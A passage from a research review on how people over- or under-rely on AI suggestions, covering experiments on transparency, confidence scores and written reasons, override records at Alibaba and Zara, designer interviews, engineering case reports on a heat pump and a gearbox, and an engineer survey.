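Asking engineers questions, as the assistant for drawing structures did, is one way to make them think before accepting a suggestion. Researchers have also tried explaining how the software produced its advice, showing confidence scores, correcting people's views of their own ability, and making them write down their reasons.

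Each change could affect over-reliance and under-reliance differently. A warning that makes people reject more suggestions, both good and bad, will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so the final designs may be no better. To help people keep good suggestions and reject bad ones, a change has to improve their ability to tell the two apart (discrimination).

### Showing how the software reached its advice

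The task most similar to choosing between brackets comes from military research. Participants direct several uncrewed vehicles, and software recommends a plan for each mission. The experiments test the effect of transparency, which means showing participants the software's goal, the facts it used, and the outcome it predicts.

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of agent transparency. For each mission, they received a top recommendation and a second choice. At every level, the top recommendation was wrong in three of the eight missions, only because the agent's reasoning omitted a requirement that came from outside information, such as the commander's intent.

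Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, but workload and response time did not. Presumably, seeing what the agent had considered helped operators notice what it had left out. However, each person saw only three wrong recommendations per level, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well any individual could spot them.

The 2024 experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* had many more trials. Each of the 131 students completed 200 missions, choosing between two vehicles with advice from a simulated recommender that was right 75% of the time. As in the vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and visibility, and on conditions such as rain. With low transparency, the screen showed the importance the recommender had assigned to each objective. With high transparency, it also showed which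 conditions the recommender had used and its predictions of how they would affect each vehicle.

Students used the advice more accurately when transparency was high. They also decided faster and reported a lower workload, even though the extra reading was expected to take time and effort. The recommender had probably saved them work, such as finding the relevant symbols on the map and estimating their effects.

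Transparency reduced over-reliance less reliably. In earlier studies, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) and Tatasciore and Loft (2024) found that it helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, but more by helping them accept correct advice than by helping them reject incorrect advice. It also made them more inclined to agree overall. Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) found that with more transparency, people rejected less of the incorrect advice and became worse at telling the two apart. A detailed display can make bad advice look well founded to somebody who doesn't check the details.

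Vehicle planning, like bracket selection, involves two options and competing objectives, but the researchers again set the weights, so the same advice was wrong for every participant. The low-transparency screen already covered the importance of the objectives, so the comparison measured how much further facts and predictions helped. The results suggest that engineers would benefit from seeing which loads and materials a program had considered. They don't show whether seeing the program's weights would help an engineer who disagreed with those weights.

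### Explanations that state the trade-off

An engineer who might disagree with how the software weights the objectives needs to know what trade-offs it made. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, developed explanations of these trade-offs for a planner that guides a mobile robot. The planner compares its chosen route with alternatives that would do better on one objective and states how much worse each would do on the others. In an experiment, the explanations improved people's understanding of the planner's trade-offs and their confidence in that understanding.

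The earlier bracket example shows why this could help. Suppose software suggests P1, with a mass of 1 kg and a deformation of 8 mm, over Q2, with 6 kg and 6 mm. With a trade-off explanation, the engineer would see that P1 saves 5 kg but adds 2 mm of deformation. The engineer then only has to decide whether avoiding 1 mm of deformation is worth more than 2.5 kg. If it is, Q2 is the better choice. This threshold is equivalent to the weight of 5/7 on deformation calculated earlier, but an engineer is more likely to have an opinion about kilograms per millimetre than about an abstract weight.

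This kind of explanation also makes a dominated suggestion obvious. If the software suggests Q1 over P2, an accurate explanation will show that Q1 is 1 kg heavier, deforms 1 mm more, and has no advantage. But this doesn't protect against wrong figures, because an explanation based on a false deformation value will state a false trade-off just as clearly. The example-based explanations in the bracket experiments gave participants another design's values but not the reason for preferring the suggested one.

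Engineers can understand a trade-off without making a better choice, because they might adopt the software's priorities simply because it presents them so precisely. To test this, researchers would need to record how engineers weight the objectives before showing them the explanation, then check whether their choices moved closer to their own weights or to the software's.

### Confidence scores from the AI

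A confidence score estimates how likely a suggestion is to be right. Scores are well calibrated if, over many cases, suggestions with 60% confidence, for example, are right about 60% of the time. In principle, an engineer can use a well-calibrated score to apply the switching rule, which compares the AI's chance of being right with the engineer's own.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested well-calibrated confidence scores from a real statistical model in *Are You Really Sure?*. In their first experiment, 94 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, saw the model's prediction, and gave a final answer. About half also saw the model's confidence. Those who saw it accepted fewer wrong predictions but also rejected more right ones, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

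The design of the task helps explain why. The model was right in nine of the ten high-confidence cases and six of the ten low-confidence ones. A person who accepted every prediction would get 15 of the 20 cases right. A person who accepted the high-confidence predictions and rejected the rest would get 13, because even the low-confidence predictions were right more often than not. Rejecting low-confidence advice improves accuracy only if the user is right more often than the model in those cases.

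The 2024 vehicle experiment found the same pattern with simpler labels. About half of the students were also told whether the recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, students rejected more incorrect advice and more correct advice, took longer, and reported a higher workload. The labels made no overall difference to accuracy at either level of transparency. In McGuirl and Sarter (2006), many pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft went further, reporting that they always disagreed with advice when the system's confidence was low.

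#### When the labels mislead

Confidence scores can do more harm when they don't match the AI's accuracy. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a scripted AI's advice, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study were right on about 26%.

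The following percentages are conversions of the odds that the researchers published.

| How the person's first answer compared with the advice | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right, advice wrong: ended up wrong | 32% | 7% | 12% |
| First answer wrong, advice right: ended up wrong | 35% | 59% | 86% |

Among people who started with a wrong answer and received correct advice, 65% ended up with the right answer when the advice was labelled high confidence, compared with 14% when it was labelled low confidence. High-confidence labels also led more people to abandon a right answer for a wrong one.

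Fregosi and colleagues describe the result as an effect of calibration. They counted a label as calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated in the opposite cases. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and 2 points on the miscalibrated ones. But for wrong advice, "miscalibrated" means "high confidence" and "calibrated" means "low confidence", so the published odds of over-reliance are identical under either description. The experiment shows that people follow high-confidence advice and ignore low-confidence advice, which helps when the label matches whether the advice is right and hurts otherwise.

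The experiment does not compare a well-calibrated AI with a badly calibrated one. Of the 20 labels each participant saw, eight matched the AI's correctness, seven did not, and five were in the middle, so the labels carried almost no information about whether the advice was right. A well-calibrated AI would also sometimes be right with low confidence, and this experiment would count each of those cases as a failure. The researchers acknowledge that some of the difference could also come from the puzzles themselves, because everyone got the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels.

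#### Confidence in what?

A confidence score for an engineering trade-off could refer to the predicted figures or to the choice between designs. Software can assign 95% confidence to the prediction that bracket P1 deforms by 8 mm and bracket Q2 by 6 mm, and engineers could test whether such predictions are well calibrated. Confidence that P1 is the better bracket also depends on how much deformation matters. An engineer who sees "95% confident" beside a suggestion might reasonably think it covers both the figures and the priorities, when it covers only the figures.

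Showing uncertainty for each objective separately would avoid this problem and help the engineer see what to check. Some vehicle studies have similarly told operators what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. According to the review of earlier work in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, this information can help people accept correct advice when they also see the software's reasoning. For a bracket, the software could warn that its deformation estimate is unreliable for an unusual shape. The engineer could then run a detailed simulation instead of having to accept or reject the suggestion immediately.

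### Calibrating people's own confidence

Knowing an AI's accuracy is of limited use to people who misjudge their own. In the truss study, self-confidence affected how often students accepted a poor AI's suggestions. In the first experiment by Ma and colleagues, a greater mismatch between people's confidence and their accuracy correlated with more under-reliance (0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34).

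Their second experiment, with 241 people and no AI, compared three ways of improving that match. Before rating their confidence, one group had to name features that might favour the opposite answer and the most likely reason they could be wrong. A second group could bet up to 10 coins on each prediction. A third practised on 20 extra cases, learning after each one whether they had been right and whether they had been over- or underconfident.

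Groups that considered the opposite answer, practised with feedback or used betting all made more accurate predictions than a control group. Considering the opposite and practising with feedback also improved the match between confidence and accuracy, but betting did not improve it significantly. Considering the opposite was more mentally demanding than the other methods. The control group had the worst match, yet rated its own confidence as more appropriate than either of the two groups whose match improved. Asking engineers whether they are overconfident is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

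In a third experiment, 57 people practised with feedback before using the income model and 60 did not. Under-reliance was lower in the group that had practised, but over-reliance did not differ significantly. People in that group more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the model's. This helped when the model's confidence matched its correctness, but it led to more errors when the model was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

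Some of the benefit may have come from ordinary training. The practice group had seen 20 more cases with answers, and its members were more accurate than the other group even before seeing the model's advice. They scored 78%, compared with the model's 75%. The researchers counted a wrong final answer as under-reliance whenever the model's advice was right, so people who get better at the task will show less under-reliance even if they treat advice the same way. Counting only cases where the person and the model initially disagreed avoids most of this problem, and the two groups' accuracy on those cases did not differ significantly. Better skill alone should also have reduced over-reliance, so training may not be the whole explanation.

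Practising with feedback would be hard to set up for trade-offs, because somebody has to decide which bracket was right in each practice case. If a company uses its own past decisions as the answers, engineers will learn the company's priorities along with their own error rate, which may be useful but is a different kind of training. Considering the opposite doesn't require a correct answer for each case. An engineer inclined to accept P1 would have to name Q2's advantage, its lower deformation, and then decide whether that matters more.

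#### Changing confidence on purpose

Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) propose deliberately raising or lowering people's self-confidence in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They asked 121 people to predict whether companies' share prices would rise or fall, then showed them an AI's prediction. When the two predictions differed, people adopted the AI's in 42% of cases where their confidence was low and 23% where it was high.

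The researchers estimate that shaping people's confidence could improve their results when working with AI by nearly 50%. They calculated this by comparing confident decisions with unconfident ones, assuming that a confident person made less confident would behave like someone who was unsure to begin with. They did not adjust anyone's confidence in the experiment to test this assumption.

The proposal is also hard to put into practice, because lowering confidence makes people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. To choose between raising and lowering confidence, the system would have to detect whether its own advice was right, and if it could do that, it could simply correct the advice.

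### Requiring a written reason

People may accept bad suggestions because accepting takes less effort than checking. Requiring people to justify each decision makes quick acceptance take more effort and prompts them to look for a reason. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and the language model GPT-4.1 then suggested eight revisions to each proposal.

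The researchers had instructed the model to make four sound suggestions and four flawed ones. The flawed suggestions cited an invented or misapplied theory, recommended irrelevant data, drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, or proposed an unsuitable structure. The main comparison was between 65 students who accepted or rejected each suggestion and 64 who also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

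| | No reason required | Written reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |

Over-reliance fell sharply, and under-reliance did not rise. The averages imply that d′, the signal detection measure of discrimination, rose from about 0.5 to 1.3, while students' bias towards accepting suggestions weakened only a little. Confidence labels had worse results, mostly making people more cautious about good and bad advice alike. Students had to give a reason whether they accepted or rejected a suggestion, so they couldn't save effort by rejecting more.

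The improvement took extra time. Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about two minutes without written reasons and five minutes with them, or roughly 22 extra seconds per suggestion. That seems a short delay for a decision about a bracket that will fly for years, but it would add up for an engineer who reviews hundreds of candidates a day.

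The reasons students wrote were often superficial. Those who accepted flawed suggestions typically wrote a few words such as "worth adding", applied a general rule that more evidence is always good, or repeated the model's argument. Some students used the same phrase to reject every flawed suggestion. Requiring reasons may have worked mainly by slowing people down, though the researchers point out that they can't identify the exact mechanism from this experiment. If engineers had to write reasons every day, they might soon start using stock phrases, and the benefit could fade.

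Students who rejected the illogical conclusion usually identified what was wrong with it, but those who rejected the irrelevant data or the unsuitable structure often wrote only that the change was unnecessary. That answer may reflect little effort, or it may be a good reason, since students know what they want their proposal to do. The researchers thought the value of the sound suggestions might also depend on each student's goals, so they studied the written reasons only for the flawed ones.

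The finding probably applies best to suggestions with a factual or logical defect, including dominated designs. For trade-offs, a written reason could instead record how the engineer weighed the objectives. If an engineer writes "accepted P1 because 5 kg matters more here than 2 mm", a colleague or customer can dispute that weighting. They could then tell a mistake from a difference in priorities, which isn't possible in most experiments in this field. Participants in the writing study didn't have to state what they were giving up, so this use is untested.

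### How often the AI errs, and in which direction

People respond to how often they think an AI is right, though not as strongly as the switching rule implies. Takayanagi and colleagues randomly assigned participants to be told that the AI's share-price prediction was either 51% or 80% accurate. When participants disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 27% of the time if told 51% and 36% of the time if told 80%. Those who believed the 80% figure and were less accurate themselves should usually have switched.

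Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told people how reliable the software was before each block of vehicle missions. People rejected more correct advice when the software was less reliable, and transparency reduced this under-reliance. Transparency also helped people reject incorrect advice from the less reliable software, but not from the more reliable one. The researchers suspected that people didn't examine the details closely when they expected the advice to be right. If so, transparency protects least against the rare errors of a good engineering tool.

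The pattern of errors can matter even when their number stays the same. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from two real machine-learning models. They had trained one model on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, so the second model's errors leaned towards dengue. They selected 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model so both appeared equally accurate.

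| Average share of relevant cases | Balanced model | Model that leaned towards dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

With the skewed model, over-reliance fell, but people rejected almost all the advice that could have helped them. The researchers think participants noticed that the model kept suggesting dengue, so they began ignoring its suggestions.

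Participants also had a good reason to reject those suggestions. The instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, but it was far more common among the fictitious patients. Someone who believed the instructions and doubted a dengue diagnosis would often score as under-relying. As in the bracket experiments, part of the measured error came from a mismatch between what participants had reason to believe and how the researchers judged correctness.

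Repeated use also changed people's own judgments. Over the session with the skewed model, participants chose dengue more and more often, even in the answers they gave before seeing its advice. They resisted many individual suggestions, but their choices gradually moved towards the model's overall pattern of answers.

A design tool that always favours light brackets could have both effects. Engineers might learn to dismiss its suggestions, even those that suit their priorities, and also gradually come to see lighter brackets as normal. That shift is harmful if the bias comes from a fault in the tool, but engineers may be learning something useful if it reflects what customers want. The disease experiment doesn't establish how likely either effect is in design work, partly because its participants were members of the public who made 120 quick diagnoses in one session.

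### Combining people and AI across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23, where g is a difference in standard deviations). The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed significantly larger gains.

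People and AI together tended to outperform either alone when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The switching rule may explain this. When the AI is more accurate, overruling it risks lowering the score and helps only if the person can recognize the cases where it is wrong. People who are more accurate than the AI can use its advice selectively and otherwise rely on their own judgment. Neither explanations nor confidence scores detectably changed the average result, which fits the mixed findings from the individual experiments.

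The participants in the bracket experiments may belong to the more promising group, but this is uncertain without a no-advice baseline. The meta-analysis also compares performance using each experiment's own definition of success. If engineers and researchers weigh the objectives differently, engineers working with the AI can appear to perform worse than the AI alone because only the AI uses the researchers' weighting.

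### Why people accept so many wrong chatbot answers

Some recent results suggest much greater over-reliance than the bracket experiments do. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants answered reasoning puzzles whose intuitive answer is wrong. They could consult a real chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either right or wrong answers.

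In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot adopted its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for right answers and giving them feedback improved performance but did not remove the effect.

These are the shares of wrong advice that people accepted in several of the experiments.

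| Experiment | Decisions counted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets, Experiment 1 | All incorrect suggestions | 17% |
| Brackets, Experiment 2 | All incorrect suggestions | 33% without examples, 17% with them |
| Writing, Tao and colleagues | All flawed suggestions | 65% without written reasons, 41% with them |
| Reasoning puzzles, Shaw and Nave | Wrong answers from a chatbot the person chose to consult | About 80% |

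The gap is too large to be explained by the bracket figures being medians and the others averages. Part of it arises because people choose to consult a chatbot when they want help, so the 80% leaves out many who were sure of their own answer. Some of those who consulted it would also have got the puzzle wrong alone, perhaps with the same tempting answer. This helps explain why accuracy fell by only 15 points even though people accepted 80% of the wrong answers.

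The bracket participants could also check the suggestion more easily, because they saw both designs and could compare their values on every objective. Somebody who asks a chatbot to solve a puzzle sees one answer and has to work out any other unaided. Similarly, the writing students saw a proposed change and had to judge for themselves whether it was sound.

A chatbot also supplies an argument for its answer, whereas the bracket software only marked one of the two designs. A fluent argument for a wrong answer may persuade people who would have questioned the answer alone. A difference in warnings is less likely to explain the gap. The bracket instructions included a warning that suggestions might be wrong, but the writing students saw a similar notice and still accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions when they didn't have to give reasons.

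Training and priorities may also have contributed. All the bracket participants had studied mechanics, and an engineer who cared most about stiffness had a reason to reject some suggestions even without noticing an error. A reasoning puzzle has one right answer, so personal priorities give people no reason to reject a wrong one.

The low following rates for brackets may therefore not apply to engineers who use a language model. An engineer who asks a chatbot for a bracket design and receives one proposal, with a persuasive justification and no alternative, is in a situation much more like that of the puzzle solvers. Researchers could test this by showing engineers the same dominated bracket marked as the suggestion in a pair of designs, alone, or alone with a written argument. They could then see how much of the difference comes from hiding the alternative and how much from the argument.

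## Evidence from working practice

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the suggestions and participants lost little by choosing badly. At work, people may use the same software for years, under company rules, and have to answer for the result. Company records, interviews, case reports and surveys give some idea of what they do, but the most reliable figures come from warehouses and shops rather than design offices.

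### Records of overrides

Several companies have let researchers study software that recommends how to pack, price or stock goods, and whose recommendations staff can override. Staff make these operations decisions thousands of times, and the results can soon be measured in time or money. This makes it easier to tell whether an override helped than it would be for a design decision, such as the shape of a bracket.

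In Alibaba Group's warehouses, an optimization algorithm tells workers which items to pack in which box and in what order. It tries to fill each box as fully as possible, but packing speed also matters. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages. According to Imdahl's slides summarizing the study, roughly three quarters of the changes in box size were to a larger box, and packing time rose by about 50%. The changes may not have caused all of that increase, because awkward items take longer to pack in any box and also make a change more likely.

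Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons why workers departed from the instructions. Sometimes workers had information that the algorithm lacked and found a better solution, and at other times they were unable or unwilling to carry out the instructions exactly. The researchers then used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In a randomized experiment, this reduced the share of targeted packages moved to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut the targeted packages' average packing time by 4.5%.

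The drop in switches probably explains only part of the saving. If a switch adds 50% to packing time, a drop of that size would save only about 2.5%. The new instructions presumably also made packing easier for workers who would have followed the old ones.

Workers followed the algorithm more often because its instructions had moved closer to what they would have done without it. People may therefore follow software more often without trusting it more. Whether the new instructions are better also depends on the relative importance of packing time and box space. Under the old instructions, workers did not move about 70% of the targeted packages to a larger box. If the new instructions assign larger boxes to those packages too, the company is using extra packaging to save packing time.

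#### Clearance prices at Zara

Managers at the fashion retailer Zara overrode their software far more often. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studies a system that recommends price cuts during end-of-season sales. The system forecasts demand and searches for the prices that would bring in the most revenue, but one manager in each country makes the final decision.

In the winter 2010 sale, managers used the recommended price in 61.0% of cases for the 34 countries where Zara owned the stores, and in 46.4% of cases for the 22 countries where franchise companies did. Managers who deviated usually set a lower price. Across all countries, the median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged that week, while the median decision was to cut it by about 20%.

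Before they had the software, managers typically cut a price when the stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale. They also merged price categories to have fewer prices to set. Many evidently kept these habits. For each extra week the stock would take to sell out, the chance of an override rose by about one percentage point. The software, in contrast, would leave some stock unsold if clearing it required price cuts that lowered total revenue.

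Zara had chosen revenue as the goal and paid managers in proportion to it. By the company's weighting, managers who cut prices just to clear stock were making an error, like an engineer who ignores weights that a customer stated in advance. Their prices could differ from those of a revenue-maximizing program even if neither had miscalculated, because the objectives were different.

A controlled field experiment also provides good evidence that the software served the company's goal. Caro and Gallien (2011) had tested it in 2008 across all Belgian and Irish stores, where it raised clearance revenue by about 6%. The experiment compared the new process with the old one, so it doesn't show that each override lost money. A manager who cut a price because of a local event missing from the software's data may have been right. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca aimed to explain why managers deviated,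 not to measure what each override cost.

The rates at which managers followed recommendations also lack a baseline. The researchers note that a manager who used the recommended price may already have had it in mind. Since the median recommendation was no change, a manager who left every price alone would have been counted as following the software at least half of the time.

Workload had opposite effects in the two groups. Each additional price to set within a product group made managers of Zara's own stores 2.6 percentage points more likely to deviate, and franchise managers 1.5 points less likely. The researchers suggest that the first group returned to old habits when the task became more complex, while the second relied more on the software. Busy engineers could plausibly react either way.

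Zara later changed the screen to draw attention to revenue. In 2011, the screen began to show how much each product group had earned relative to the value of its initial stock. This had no detectable effect on how often franchise managers followed the recommendations, compared with managers of Zara's own stores. In 2012, Zara added each manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year, and the rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations rose by about 9.5 points relative to the other group. Managers may have needed a comparison to make sense of the revenue figure.

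Zara made both changes everywhere at once, so this was not a randomized experiment. Franchise managers who had followed the software least gained the most (15 points), while those who had followed it most dropped by 5 points. Some of that pattern could be regression to the mean, since managers with an unusually low or high rate in one period tend to be closer to average in the next.

#### When overrides help

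A field experiment at a retailer of car replacement parts gives more direct evidence on whether overrides help. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report that merchants' overrides of a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing but lowered it for mature and declining ones.

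One likely reason is that a tool based on past sales has little data on new products, while merchants may know why demand is rising. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern at a large retailer, where managers improved on a model's forecasts when historical data were limited or conditions were very uncertain. They could also make the forecasts worse, especially when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives favored something other than accuracy.

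The car parts retailer might therefore do best by allowing overrides only for growing products. This resembles the earlier example of an engineer who follows the AI only on hard decisions, except that here the tool, rather than the person, performs poorly in some cases. A surrogate model trained on conventional brackets may also perform poorly on an unusual one, although the engineer may have little experience of such brackets either.

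Some overrides are only partial. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who postponed orders the software recommended and rushed to place orders it had not recommended. A study that checked only whether the goods were eventually ordered would miss the postponements.

Override rates also vary widely. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a consumer electronics company whose experts overrode inventory software more than 80% of the time, compared with 5.8% of packages at Alibaba. Part of the difference probably comes from what counts as an override. At Zara, any difference from the recommended price counted.

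### Designers who have to beat a score

Advertising designers make choices closer to those in engineering design, because they have to balance how well an advertisement works against how it looks and how long it takes to make. For *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 graphic designers at a Japanese online advertising company in September and October 2024. Since 2020, the company had used a machine-learning model, trained on past advertisements, that gives each draft a single score predicting its performance, based on measures such as how often people click.

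Designers can't ignore the model, because they have to revise each draft until it scores higher than the best-performing advertisement already running in the same project. They typically finish about nine designs a day.

Some designers had come to defer to the score. One trusted the model more than their own judgment because it had no personal taste, and argued that a woman in her twenties can't judge what will appeal to men in their sixties. Another found it easier to let the AI choose when there were many projects and little time. A third used to ask colleagues what they thought of a design but no longer needed to.

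Other designers relied on the model for effectiveness and took responsibility for appearance themselves. One of them at first tried to score as high as possible, but noticed that higher-scoring advertisements did not reliably perform better and now aims only to pass. Treating the score as a minimum requirement is sensible when a model covers only one objective, because designers can apply their own priorities to every draft that passes. But the company's rule is to reject a draft that falls just short, however good it looks.

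One of the most experienced designers refused to separate the two objectives, arguing that an advertisement is effective because of its visual choices. This designer lost all trust in the model after it gave a high score to an image of the Earth exploding in a project aimed at women. They still had to submit work that beat the required score, and when the sales team asked why they had chosen an image, they could answer that it had a winning score. Someone looking only at a record of submitted designs would have seen this designer complying with the model like everyone else, despite their stated lack of trust.

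The rule also gave designers a reason to raise the score without improving the advertisement. All but two complained about the time they spent on small adjustments, and one admitted to using "non-essential strategies" to win when time was short.

Because the company measures how published advertisements perform, designers can sometimes see that the model scored a weak advertisement too high. Nobody discovers when it scored a strong one too low, because that advertisement never runs.

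The interviews probably understate the conflict. The interviewers worked for the parent company, which had developed the model, and a manager selected the participants. Ogawa and colleagues also acknowledge that designers who strongly disliked the system may have left or never joined.

People who are free to ignore a score may behave differently. *Understanding How AI-Assisted Evaluation Influences Innovative Processes, Collaboration, and Creative Confidence* (Wang, Li and Zhu, 2026) describes a workshop in which six teams of design students ranked their concepts and then saw scores and reasons from a generative AI evaluator. The teams seldom changed their final priorities. They had limited reason to, because the AI's rankings already agreed moderately with theirs (correlation 0.58).

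The students' trust in the AI barely changed, but their average rating of teamwork fell from 4.40 to 3.78 and their creative confidence from 4.17 to 3.58. No group did the same exercise without the AI, so fatigue or time pressure could explain the declines.

### Two engineering cases from 2026

Case reports can show how someone found a particular flaw, which surveys and company records rarely do. Two reports from 2026 cover a home heating installation and a student gearbox. Both are mainly about meeting fixed requirements rather than trading one objective against another.

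#### A heat pump installation

Gass's *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* follows the wiring design for a house with two heat pump systems, one larger than the other. The designer consulted an unnamed AI tool. Each outdoor unit needed its own circuit and powered an indoor unit. According to the manufacturer's label, the larger system needed wires that could carry at least 22 amps and a circuit breaker of no more than 30 amps.

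The AI's first suggestions resembled common household practice, including 12 AWG copper wire (lower AWG numbers mean thicker wire). The designer then raised the missing constraints one at a time.

| AI's suggestion | Problem, according to Gass | What exposed it | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 AWG wire for the larger system | Too thin for the current | Asking the AI to justify the size from the electrical code's tables | 10 AWG |
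| Single-pole breakers, in some answers | A 240-volt circuit needs a breaker with two linked poles | Stating the voltage arrangement | Two-pole breakers |
| Ordinary indoor cable | Unsuitable for wet outdoor conditions | Stating that the equipment was outdoors | Wet-rated wire in conduit |
| 30-amp breaker for the smaller system | The manufacturer allowed at most 25 amps | Checking the manufacturer's limit | 25-amp breaker |

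The AI usually corrected itself once the designer named a constraint. But a designer who did not know that a 240-volt circuit needs a two-pole breaker would have had no reason to mention it. Gass describes the suggestions as internally consistent, though they were based on wrong assumptions about the house, so reading the first answer carefully might not have helped either.

In these examples, the software lacked a requirement. Most don't depend on anyone's priorities, since a breaker above the manufacturer's limit is wrong however the designer weighs cost against convenience. One decision, the choice of wire size, did involve a trade-off. Gass says 12 AWG wire would have met the requirements for the smaller system, but the designer chose 10 AWG to match the larger one and make later inspection easier. A designer who cared more about the cost of copper could have kept the thinner wire without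 making an error.

Even the choice of wire for the larger system is debatable. Gass says that 12 AWG wire is generally limited to 20 amps in this application, yet accepts it for the smaller system, which has a 25-amp breaker. Gass also faults the AI for omitting a 25% margin, but the minimum current on a manufacturer's label normally includes that margin. The US code also has separate rules for air-conditioning circuits. Another electrician might have accepted 12 AWG wire with suitable insulation for both systems. Gass reports no independent review of the question.

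The record of the conversation is also imperfect, because Gass reconstructed the dialogue and the paper's summary table lists the first breaker suggestion for the smaller system as 20 amps, not 30. The case is therefore better evidence of which questions can expose a flaw than of how often this AI made mistakes.

#### A student gearbox

*Use of AI as a Design Aid* (Hekman, 2026) describes a university course in which 52 students, in 15 groups, designed a gearbox with a 15:1 speed ratio. Students could use any AI tool, and seven groups documented using one, mostly ChatGPT. Two of these groups used AI for most of their calculations. One verified the results, and the other trusted them without question.

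Grades were not clearly related to AI use, but 15 groups are too few to reveal much. All groups also received a worked solution after the first half of the project, which kept early mistakes from affecting later work.

Hekman then tried the project with Microsoft Copilot, running GPT-5.1. Copilot got the numbers of gear teeth, the bearings and the key (the small part that locks a gear to its shaft) right on the first attempt. Most of the other steps needed correction, and it never produced a usable shaft layout.

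Hekman used knowledge of the subject to catch several of Copilot's errors. Copilot did not account for the second pair of gears turning more slowly and so carrying larger forces at the same power. It misapplied an angle from the gear catalogue and, when corrected, switched to a wrong formula. It also sized a shaft as if the steady twisting load kept reversing direction. Hekman corrected this by pointing it to the appropriate theory.

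Other errors were visible in the output. Copilot wrote code to plot the bending moment along a shaft, but the first plot left out the forces from the bearings. The curve should have returned to zero at the end of the shaft, but after two corrections it still did not, because Copilot had used the gear's width instead of its radius. Hekman had already corrected that error in an earlier step. An engineer can make a check like the return to zero without knowing the right answer, because any correct answer has to pass it.

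Students may have made the opposite mistake and rejected good advice. Copilot chose bearings by the proper method, but they differed from those in the textbook, and Hekman suspects that students may have mistaken the difference for an error. One student complained that AI was almost always wrong because it used different datasheets or values from those provided in class. In the survey after the project, 18 comments mentioned problems with accuracy, but some of these may describe reasonable answers based on different assumptions.

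### What surveys of engineers measure

Surveys reach many more engineers, but they record what people say about their behaviour. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026), published in February, draws on Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), which presents the company's own survey. Omni Calculator publishes online calculators, and on the same page it recommends them for the precise calculations that it says AI often gets wrong.

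Buntz (2026), in *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI*, reports that the survey ran online from 20 January to 12 February 2026 and had 403 respondents in the United States (Omni Calculator gives 402). They identified themselves as engineers or engineering students, so the "86% of engineers" in the headlines includes students.

The survey found that 86% of respondents used AI tools in their engineering work or studies. It reported trust only for these 347 users. Of them, 88.8% trusted AI results only with verification, 5.8% (about 20 people) trusted them without hesitation, and 5.5% did not trust them at all.

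Users verified AI results in very different ways. About 52% said they do a quick calculation by hand and 29% said they consult a manual or textbook, but 14% said they trust the result if the reasoning looks correct. Someone relying on that last check could easily have missed the flaws in the heat pump design. Allwork.Space presents the 14% as the share of engineers who trust AI's reasoning, although the figure comes from the question about how people verify results.

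The form of a question can change the answer considerably. When asked whether AI had saved them time, 93% of users said yes, but only 71% chose saving time when they could select up to three benefits. The finding that just 9% believe AI improves accuracy probably has the same limitation, so some of the other 91% may also see an improvement but not consider it a main benefit.

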